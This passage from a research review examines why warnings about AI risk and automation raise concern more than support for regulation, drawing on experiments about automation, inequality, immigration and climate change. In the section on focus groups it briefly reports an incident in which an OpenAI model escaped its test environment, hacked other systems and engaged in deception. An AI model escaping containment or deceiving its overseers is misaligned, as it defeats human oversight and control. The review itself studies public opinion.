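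A stronger test would greatly change people's sense of fairness and see whether their support for policy changed too. Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, did this with about 8,000 people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. Everyone read about a firm introducing a new computer-based technology. One group read a news article about the resulting job and wage losses. Another read a general statement that predicted some job losses, some job gains and possibly lower prices. A third saw four tables with randomly varied figures for prices, jobs and wages.

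The table shows average answers in the group that read only about losses, and how far the other groups differed from it, in points on the survey's scales.

| Answer | Losses only | Losses and gains in general terms | Losses and gains in figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's decision was fair | 3.23 | +0.45 | +0.14 |
| Tax companies that replace workers with machines | 3.51 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Introduce a basic income | 3.54 | −0.07 | −0.05 |
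| Spend more to support laid-off workers | 3.66 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| Retrain workers for new jobs | 4.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

Only the changes in fairness were significant. Support for guaranteed jobs and for restrictions on trade and immigration did not change either.

Support for the automation tax is the most informative result, because the tax penalises the decision that people were judging. The general description made that decision seem fairer by 0.45 points. The confidence interval for the description's effect on support for the tax runs from about −0.13 to +0.06 points, so support fell by less than a third as much as perceived fairness rose, if it fell at all. Fairness has less bearing on support for retraining, since someone can think a firm was right to automate and still want to help the workers it no longer needs.

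An earlier experiment by Jeffrey had the opposite result. According to Magistro and colleagues, a message about automation in politicised language strengthened people's belief that the resulting inequality would be unfair, which increased their support for redistribution. But politicised language may also affect anger or people's sense of which side to be on. In addition, Jeffrey's control group read nothing about automation or job loss, so the effect includes people's response to the threat itself.

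### Costs and trade-offs

People who become more afraid of AI may keep the same views on policy because they also want what AI offers. A patient who learns that a drug has worse side effects than expected may keep taking it if nothing else works. If this explanation is right, a message about AI's dangers alone should raise support for restrictions more than one that also mentions benefits such as cheaper goods or better medicine.

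One possible explanation is that people who fear AI also see its benefits, and that this weakens the effect of a warning. An experiment by Magistro and colleagues provides evidence against the simplest form of this explanation, though it is not decisive. People who read only about automation's losses were no more supportive of taxing it than people who also read about its gains. But those who read only about losses may have thought of the benefits on their own. And because every group read about job losses, the experiment did not measure the effect of a warning compared with no warning, or whether benefits weaken that effect.

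People's responses to the tables of figures do show that they weigh benefits. Each table combined different figures at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each figure affected judgements of fairness. Price mattered most, and people were much more likely to call the firm's decision fair if the product became 20% or 50% cheaper than if its price stayed the same. They also responded to the number of jobs lost or gained and to wage cuts, but not to wage rises.

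In the online appendix by Magistro and colleagues, people who had correctly worked out the costs and benefits in their first table were more sensitive to prices and to the number of skilled jobs. This suggests that people gave the numbers some thought when they responded to prices. But they were judging the firm's decision, and cheaper goods may make automation seem more acceptable without reducing the wish to help the people it displaces. Cheaper goods may even make that help seem more affordable.

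Promises of AI's benefits seem to have had limited appeal in the Engagious groups. Participants also heard an argument against safety rules, based on claims that AI would rapidly improve health, lifespan, food production and the economy. They did not believe many of the claims and did not accept that AI would solve the problem of its own energy use.

None of this evidence tests the downsides of the policy itself, which ought to matter most. A pause might delay useful products, a licensing regime might protect large companies from competitors, and either might help a rival country. The experiments on warnings about AI seldom mention such downsides, and surveys that do often mention them for only some policies, as the Spanish survey by Gallego and colleagues did.

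A useful experiment would warn people about AI and then tell a random half of them what the proposed rules would cost. If cost explains why fear often fails to raise support, the warning should raise support more when people believe the policy is cheap. A ceiling effect could hide this difference if almost everyone already supported the cheap version.

### Satisfaction with existing rules

When people are asked whether government should do more about AI, they may compare the danger with what government already does. Someone who believes existing rules can handle AI might become more worried and still see no need for new ones. If so, warnings should raise support for new rules least among people who consider the current ones adequate.

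The main evidence comes from *Understanding support for AI regulation*, which analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023, when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal. The researchers fitted a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show how answers to different questions depend on one another. Software searched for the set of arrows that best accounted for the answers, then estimated how likely each answer was, given the answers to the questions with arrows leading to it.

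Opinions of the proposed EU rules were the strongest predictor of support for legal requirements for AI. By the researchers' measure, they explained 32.9% of the variance in that support, compared with 13.4% for voting intention and 12.3% for having recently seen or heard about AI in the media. Fear that AI would become uncontrollable explained only 0.4%, but it explained 87.7% of the variance in opinions of the EU rules. It looks as though fear makes people think the rules are too weak, and that belief makes them want legal requirements.

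The answers themselves fit that chain less well.

| Opinion of the proposed EU rules | Share of people | Thought there should be legal requirements for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not strict enough | 32% | 93% |
| Appropriate | 49% | 92% |
| Too strict | 11% | 73% |
| Don't know | 8% | 88% |

People who were satisfied with the proposed rules were almost exactly as likely to want legal requirements as people who found them too weak. The 11% who found them too strict differed, but many of them may simply dislike regulation. The question asked whether there should be legal requirements at all, so someone who thought the EU had got the rules right would naturally say yes without wanting anything stricter. The study therefore cannot show whether satisfaction with existing rules reduces demand for more.

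The study's high percentages of variance also make these relationships look stronger than they are. Its probabilities imply that opinions of the EU rules account for less than 5% of the variation in whether individuals wanted legal requirements, and that fear accounts for about 9% of the variation in whether they called the EU rules too weak. The published percentages probably describe variation in the network's predictions, which differ much less than people's actual answers.

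Only 23% of people had heard of the EU rules before the interview. Most of the others still gave an opinion on the rules, which probably reflected their general attitude to AI or to regulation. The data are also correlational, so they do not establish whether fear makes rules seem weak or weak rules make people afraid.

Ladreit provides limited experimental evidence. Fewer than 10% of the Americans in that survey thought their government was very efficient. Among them, learning that machines had caused the layoffs lowered support for retraining and financial help by about 0.38 standard deviations. Ladreit interprets this to mean that people who think government works well see less need for it to intervene. The result may not hold up, because it rests on fewer than 100 people in each group and is one of many comparisons between subgroups.

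Confidence in government may have two opposite effects on support for a new AI policy. It could make the policy seem more likely to work, which should raise support, but also less necessary, which should lower it. An experiment that measured only general confidence could find no effect because the two cancelled out. Researchers would need to ask people separately how well existing rules control AI and how much a proposed rule would add.

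### Looking away from the danger

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that warnings of extinction set off psychological defences. It draws on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people so anxious that they protect themselves by minimising, avoiding or rejecting what they have heard, and by holding more tightly to the views they already had. By this reasoning, people would pay attention to a warning that AI will kill everyone, but then dismiss it.

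Denial cannot explain why people's belief in the risks rises while their support for policy does not, because denial would keep both from rising. People who dismiss a warning should not report more danger after reading it, but participants in the experiments by Roniger and by Hoes and Gilardi did. In Roniger's study, readers who were more frightened also intended to read and talk about the dangers more.

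Avoidance could still matter outside surveys. Survey respondents have agreed to read what the researcher shows them, but newspaper readers can skip a warning, which would reduce its audience. People might also accept a warning and answer a survey accordingly, then stop thinking about it, so that its effects fade. Neither possibility would explain why a warning raises fear but not support for regulation when people answer both questions within minutes of each other.

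*From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites internet searches as evidence that the public does not engage with the risk of extinction. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite open letters from prominent researchers and an international summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. This contrast suggests that a story about one child can attract more attention than a warning about human extinction. But people may search little for extinction because they avoid the subject, don't believe in the risk, or see nothing to look up.

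Turnout at protests is similarly hard to interpret. The campaign group PauseAI drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. People rarely protest about the things that worry them, so turnout doesn't measure the views of those who stayed at home.

A counterexample in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* also weakens the argument that reminders of death prevent engagement. The paper counts *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a success in changing opinion and policy, even though it was about mass death. The paper's explanation is that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If so, reminders of death do not prevent engagement when the danger feels real, and the obstacle is that the danger feels remote.

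The evidence is better on job loss that threats raise support for policy less when they feel remote. Support rose after people received bad news about their own occupations in Golin and Rauh's experiment, but not after Ladreit's story about machines. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so a proper test would randomly give people the same forecast about either their own occupation or the whole economy. Distance in time does not seem to have the same effect, since Menon and Zhang's most distant forecast was the only one that significantly raised worry.

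Two rounds of focus groups by Engagious suggest that a real incident makes AI catastrophe seem less remote than warnings from AI executives do. The script for the first round cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second script replaced them with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Catastrophe seemed much more plausible to participants in this round, most of whom had not heard of the incident.

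The comparison was not randomised, and Engagious had also rewritten other parts of the script. The comparison is about how to make people believe in the risk. Remoteness may explain why some warnings do not frighten people, but participants in the first round already supported the proposed measures even though they did not find catastrophe plausible.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* also cites people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth as a cause. But this tendency would likewise keep risk beliefs low, so it cannot explain why those beliefs rise without support for policy rising too. The paper reports no experiment on whether correcting the tendency changes views of AI policy.

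### How far researchers have tested each explanation

| Explanation for the gap | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People doubt that the policy would reduce the risk | Supported by correlation only | In Roniger's study, belief in the effectiveness of regulation went with support for an agency. Ladreit improved opinions of government in general without raising policy support |
| People distrust the government that would regulate | Supported by correlation only | Trust goes with support for regulating firms, but trusting people did not respond more to Ladreit's article. Focus groups suggest that the wording of the policy matters |
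| People do not think the harm is unfair | Tested by experiment, with mixed results | Magistro and colleagues changed perceived fairness without changing policy support, while Jeffrey changed both |
| People value the benefits of the technology | Tested by experiment for automation, not supported | Mentioning benefits did not lower support for any policy in the experiment by Magistro and colleagues |
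| People think the policy costs too much | Untested for AI | No experiment described here varied both a warning and the cost of the policy |
| People think existing rules are enough | Supported by correlation only, and weakly | In Germany, people satisfied with the proposed EU rules wanted legal requirements as often as people who found them too weak |
| People deny or avoid thoughts of death | Tested indirectly by experiment, not supported | Warnings of catastrophe raised risk beliefs. Avoidance outside surveys remains untested for AI |
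| The danger seems remote from people's own lives | Tested by experiment for job loss, untested for catastrophe | Bad news about people's own occupations raised support for redistribution in Golin and Rauh's experiment |
| People underestimate exponential growth | Untested for AI | Evidence comes from other subjects |

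## Does the same gap appear on climate change, inequality and immigration?

Experiments on income inequality found the same gap between concern and policy support years before most of the AI studies, and research on climate change suggests it exists there too. Immigration is different because correcting people's beliefs about it did not clearly change how threatened they felt.

### Inequality and the estate tax

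Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015), in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, gave about half of 3,741 Americans an interactive online lesson about inequality and taxes between January 2011 and August 2012. People entered their household income and saw how many households earned more, then what they would have earned if the growth since 1980 had been shared evenly. They also saw a chart in which the economy grew faster when top tax rates were high. A final page explained that the estate tax, a tax on what people leave when they die, affects only the largest 0.1% of estates. The control group went straight to the questions.

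| Answer | Control group | Effect of the lesson | Effect in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality is a very serious problem | 28.5% | +10.4 points | 0.23 |
| Raise income taxes on millionaires | 74.0% | +5.0 points | 0.11 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 69.0% | +3.3 points | 0.07 |
| Raise the estate tax | 17.1% | +35.7 points | 0.95 |
| Would petition a senator to raise the estate tax | 23.4% | +6.5 points | 0.15 |

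Support for food stamps, which help poor families buy groceries, did not rise significantly. Neither did support for a tax credit for low earners.

Kuziemko and colleagues describe the policy effects as small, apart from the effect on the estate tax, but a moderate pass-through from concern to policy support would produce small effects. The lesson did not mention the minimum wage, yet support for raising it grew about 0.3 SD for each SD of added concern. An experiment with 600 people per group would have had less than a one-in-four chance of detecting that change, and its researchers would probably have reported no effect on policy support. The effect on support for millionaires' taxes is harder to interpret because the lesson raised concern and also included direct arguments for higher taxes.

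The lesson was long, and 20% of the people assigned to it quit, compared with 9% of the control group. To check how much this could matter, Kuziemko and colleagues assumed first that everyone who quit held typical liberal views, and then that they all held typical conservative views. Neither assumption reversed the direction of any main result.

The estate tax is the exception because people were badly wrong about who pays it. In a follow-up experiment, only 12% of the control group picked the correct share of people who pay it from seven options, slightly below chance. In the same experiment, a page about the tax, with a picture of a mansion, raised support for a higher estate tax by 29 points without significantly changing concern about inequality. Four plain sentences about who pays raised support by 11 points.

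The effect on views of the estate tax also partly lasted. Kuziemko and colleagues questioned 145 people again a month after the lesson. Among them, the effect had fallen from 34 points to about 20.

### Trust in government and the link to policy

The lesson on inequality lowered trust in government by 2.9 percentage points, from 16%. Kuziemko and colleagues suggest that people partly blamed politicians for letting inequality grow and doubted that the same politicians would fix it.

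Researchers tested whether distrust of government reduces support for policy by asking some of 899 people questions designed to remind them what they disliked about government, such as whether politicians work to enrich themselves and their largest donors. The questions lowered trust by 5.8 points. They also lowered support for aid to the poor, food stamps and public housing by about 0.15 points each on a scale from 0 to 4. Support for the minimum wage did not change, perhaps because employers pay it and no tax money passes through the government.

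In the original experiment, the lesson lowered trust half as much as these questions did. If the questions affected support for aid to the poor only through trust, a rough calculation suggests that the lesson's effect on trust would have reduced that support by about 0.08 SD. That is as large as the lesson's total effect on support for the minimum wage, so distrust could have cancelled out a real increase in support for direct aid.

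This is good evidence that distrust lowers support for some policies, but weaker evidence that it prevents concern from turning into support, because Kuziemko and colleagues did not vary concern and trust in the same experiment. Ladreit's experiment on automation, which compared trusting and distrustful people, found no sign that trust made news about layoffs more persuasive.

Kuziemko and colleagues had more success when they showed people how policies help. In one version, people worked out a monthly budget for a family like their own and compared it with the poverty line. In another, they did a similar exercise but also learned what a minimum-wage job pays and how much food stamps add.

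| | Poverty is a very serious problem | Support for the minimum wage (0 to 4) | Support for food stamps (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget exercise | +8.9 points | +0.05 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant at 5%) |
| Budget exercise with policy information | −0.6 points (not significant) | +0.32 | +0.31 |

The version of the exercise that raised concern more increased policy support less. The difference in support between the two versions is fairly clear for the minimum wage, but for food stamps it could easily be due to chance. The result fits the idea that people need to see how a policy would work before they support it. But the policy information did not consistently increase support for higher taxes to pay for the programmes.

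### Correcting beliefs about immigration

Americans greatly overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. In one study that the political scientist John Sides recalls in Good Authority, the average guess was 28% of the population, when the true figure was 12%. People who guess high also tend to be more hostile to immigration, so correcting the number seems likely to soften their views.

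Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, ran seven survey experiments over 11 years to test whether telling people the correct size of the immigrant population changes their attitudes to immigration. The correct figure changed people's estimates. In one experiment, estimates fell by six percentage points among people who read it and by 11 among people who guessed first and were then corrected. But it did not consistently change their views on the consequences of immigration or on how many immigrants the country should admit.

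The individual experiments show that a single result can mislead. The working-paper version by Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016) covers four of the surveys. It compares people who received the correct figure with people who only guessed, and measures their views on a scale from 1 (increase immigration a lot) to 5 (decrease it a lot).

| Survey | Effect of correct information on support for less immigration |
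|---|---|
| 2006 | +0.24 (p = 0.05) |
| 2008 | −0.29 (p = 0.03) |
| 2010, Knowledge Networks | +0.23 (p = 0.04) |
| 2010, YouGov | +0.04 (not significant) |

A researcher who had run only the 2008 survey would have concluded that facts make people more welcoming, and one who had run only the 2006 survey could have concluded that facts backfire. When Hopkins and colleagues combined the two 2010 surveys, the effect was 0.10 points away from openness, with a standard error of 0.07, which rules out a shift towards openness of more than about 0.04 points. People who had overestimated the most responded no differently from others, and information about immigrants in a person's own ZIP code had no clear effect either. AI researchers have hardly begun to repeat their tests in this way, and their conclusions often depend on one experiment per message.

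The immigration experiments, often cited as another case of beliefs changing without policy views, changed beliefs about how many immigrants there are. Hopkins and colleagues also asked whether immigrants would take jobs or threaten the American way of life, and an index that included those answers didn't consistently move. Learning the number therefore seems not to have changed how threatened people felt. In the AI experiments with a gap, people did report more concern, but their support for policy didn't rise with it. The immigration results cannot show whether people who came to see more threat would want different policies.

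The immigration findings are more useful as a warning about correlations. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that people who dislike immigration for other reasons may give high estimates of the number of immigrants as a result. Polls that link fear of AI with support for regulating it have the same problem, because they can't show that the fear causes the support.

Other facts about immigrants have sometimes changed attitudes more. In one experiment, showing Americans five statistics about the size and characteristics of the immigrant population improved their attitudes towards legal immigrants, mostly among Republicans and others who had started out more negative. In another experiment, such effects lasted at least a month. *Immigration is difficult* reports that explaining how hard it is to immigrate legally is a more promising way to change policy preferences than challenging sceptics' beliefs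 about immigration's effects or numbers. Similarly, people changed their views on the estate tax after learning how the tax itself works.

Giving people facts about the supposed harm has not reliably changed their attitudes, however. In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026) gave Americans accurate information about Mexican immigrants' use of welfare and again found little effect on attitudes. They point to motivated reasoning and shifting goalposts, meaning that people who lose one reason for a view may find another.

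### Climate change

Climate research has enough experiments for a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies. *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021) covers 76 experiments with 76,033 participants. The table shows the average effects of messages meant to strengthen belief in climate change or support for action. Each unit is close to one standard deviation.

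| Outcome | Average effect | Number of independent samples |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change is happening | 0.12 | 33 |
| Humans are causing it | 0.10 | 30 |
| Perceived risk | 0.11 | 17 |
| Concern or worry | 0.08 | 17 |
| Policy support | 0.01 | 34 |

The effect on policy support was significantly smaller than on every other kind of attitude listed. Rode and colleagues suggest this is because policies have costs, people need to understand how a policy would solve the problem, and many of the messages were designed to change belief rather than policy views.

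This is the broadest evidence of a gap on any subject discussed here, but it does not rule out that belief influences policy support. The messages raised perceived risk by only 0.11 SD. If each 1 SD rise in perceived risk raised policy support by 0.2 SD, the messages would raise support by about 0.02 SD, almost the same as the average that Rode and colleagues found. If it raised support by 0.5 SD, the predicted effect would be 0.055 SD, which is harder to reconcile with the result. The figures also come from partly different experiments, since twice as many samples measured policy support as perceived risk.

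Polls on climate change suggest that judgements of a policy matter at least as much as fear of the problem. In a meta-analysis of 89 datasets from 33 countries, with 119,465 participants, support for climate taxes and laws correlated with believing that a policy is fair (0.65) and believing that it is effective (0.54). The correlations were weaker for concern about climate change (0.48), perceived risk (0.31) and trust (0.23).

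Effectiveness is not clearly a stronger predictor of support than concern, because their confidence intervals overlap considerably (0.45 to 0.63 and 0.37 to 0.58). Both fairness and effectiveness are clearly stronger predictors than perceived risk. Support had a correlation of 0.73 with whether people thought a policy distributes its burdens and benefits fairly, but only 0.17 with whether they thought it was fair to them personally.

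These correlations don't show whether a message that changed people's minds about fairness would also change their support for a policy. People may call a carbon tax fair because they already like it, and when Magistro and colleagues made automation seem fairer in an experiment, policy support stayed the same. However, their experiment changed how fair a firm's decision seemed, while the climate surveys asked how fair the policy was.

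Political trust may matter more for differences between countries than for differences within one. According to Umeå University's *Political distrust a major barrier to climate action*, people in high-trust countries such as Sweden are more open to high taxes on fossil fuels. In countries with little political trust, such as Poland and Spain, even people who believe in climate change do not support raising these taxes. Countries differ in many other ways, but one would expect this pattern if distrust kept people who believe in climate change from supporting policies to address it.

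The main counterexample to the idea that policy views hardly move is *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), which tested 11 expert-proposed interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. It measured belief, policy support, willingness to share information and effort on a tree-planting task. With around 5,000 people per intervention, it could detect effects on policy support as small as about 0.06 SD, which nearly all of the AI experiments would probably miss.

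Making climate change seem closer raised belief in it the most, by 2.3%, but writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most. The effects were small and largely limited to people who were not climate sceptics. So a short exercise can raise policy support, and a researcher who tested only the best intervention for belief would have underestimated by how much.

### The gateway belief model

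In the gateway belief model, which some climate researchers support, people who learn that scientists agree about climate change become more convinced that it is real and caused by humans. They then worry more about it, and these changes lead them to support public action.

van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested the model on 1,104 Americans. Participants answered questions before and after seeing one of several messages about the scientific consensus, or no such message. The messages raised the estimated share of scientists who agree by 12.8 percentage points compared with the control group. Using mediation analysis, the researchers concluded that this change increased support for action through belief and worry.

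Their estimates imply a very small final effect. All the beliefs, and support for action, are on scales from 0 to 100. Multiplying the effects along each path gives:

belief that climate change is happening: 12.8 × 0.12 ≈ 1.5 points

belief that humans are causing it: 12.8 × 0.15 ≈ 1.9 points

worry: 12.8 × 0.07 + 1.5 × 0.07 + 1.9 × 0.13 ≈ 1.3 points

support for action: 1.5 × 0.08 + 1.9 × 0.08 + 1.3 × 0.19 ≈ 0.5 points

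Even if every step in the model is right, a rise of nearly 13 points in perceived agreement therefore increased support by only half a point. The study also measured support with a general question about whether people should do more about climate change. Support for a particular tax might have risen even less.

The mediation evidence has the usual weakness that the researchers randomly assigned the messages but not the later beliefs or worry. Their design is better than most because it compares changes in each person's answers, which removes most of the influence of lasting differences such as a general distrust of technology. But people who are easily persuaded, or who want to please the researcher, may raise all their answers together, which would look in the model like one belief changing another.

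In a 2019 mediation analysis, Ma and colleagues found that consensus messages provoked reactance, the irritation people feel when someone seems to be pushing them towards a view, and that this lowered policy support. Rode (2022) points out that the messages' total effect on policy support in that study is unknown. They could have annoyed some people and still raised support overall.

The two accounts are therefore compatible. In the meta-analysis by Rode and colleagues, consensus messages improved climate attitudes by 0.09 SD on average, which is evidence against a general backlash. However, that figure combines beliefs with policy support, so it does not show whether changes in belief lead to support for policy.

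### What carries over to AI

Climate change is the closest parallel to AI catastrophe. No one can escape either danger alone, and the policies against both impose costs now to prevent harm later. The climate results therefore give some reason to expect messages about AI risk to change beliefs more than policy views. The inequality experiments are closer to the experiments on job loss from AI, because in both, people have to decide whether they want government to tax and spend.

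Partisanship does not obviously explain the climate gap, although climate policy divides the American parties and views on AI have had less time to harden along party lines. In the Engagious focus groups, for example, both conservatives and liberals supported specific AI safety measures. On climate, Rode and colleagues found similar average effects among liberals (0.09), moderates (0.09) and conservatives (0.07), and no sign that the difference between kinds of attitude varied with politics. Their test could have missed medium-sized differences, and liberals' attitudes may have had less room to change.

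The political divide on climate change is no larger for policy support than for belief. Across 60 countries, Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024), in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, found that liberals and conservatives differed by 0.35 SD on belief and 0.27 SD on policy support. If AI remains less partisan than climate change, messages may change both risk beliefs and policy support more easily without narrowing the gap between them.

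People's unfamiliarity with AI policies could make the gap for AI either smaller or larger. It could be smaller because the estate tax suggests that a few facts can greatly increase support for a policy people misunderstand, and few people can know much about how an AI licensing agency would work. But those facts removed a specific reason for opposition, the belief that ordinary families pay the tax, and people who know nothing about AI licensing may have no such mistake to correct. The gap could be larger because greater concern gives people little reason to choose a policy if they don't know what it does. Kuziemko and colleagues found that many people knew little about the tax credit for low earners, so they suggest caution in interpreting its failure to gain support.

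The comparison is also limited because support for regulating AI is already high, while support for the estate tax began at only 17% and had far more room to grow. But room to grow doesn't guarantee a large effect. When Kuziemko and colleagues asked people to choose a tax rate for the richest 1%, the control group chose 30% on average, which left plenty of room, yet the lesson raised the average by less than one percentage point.
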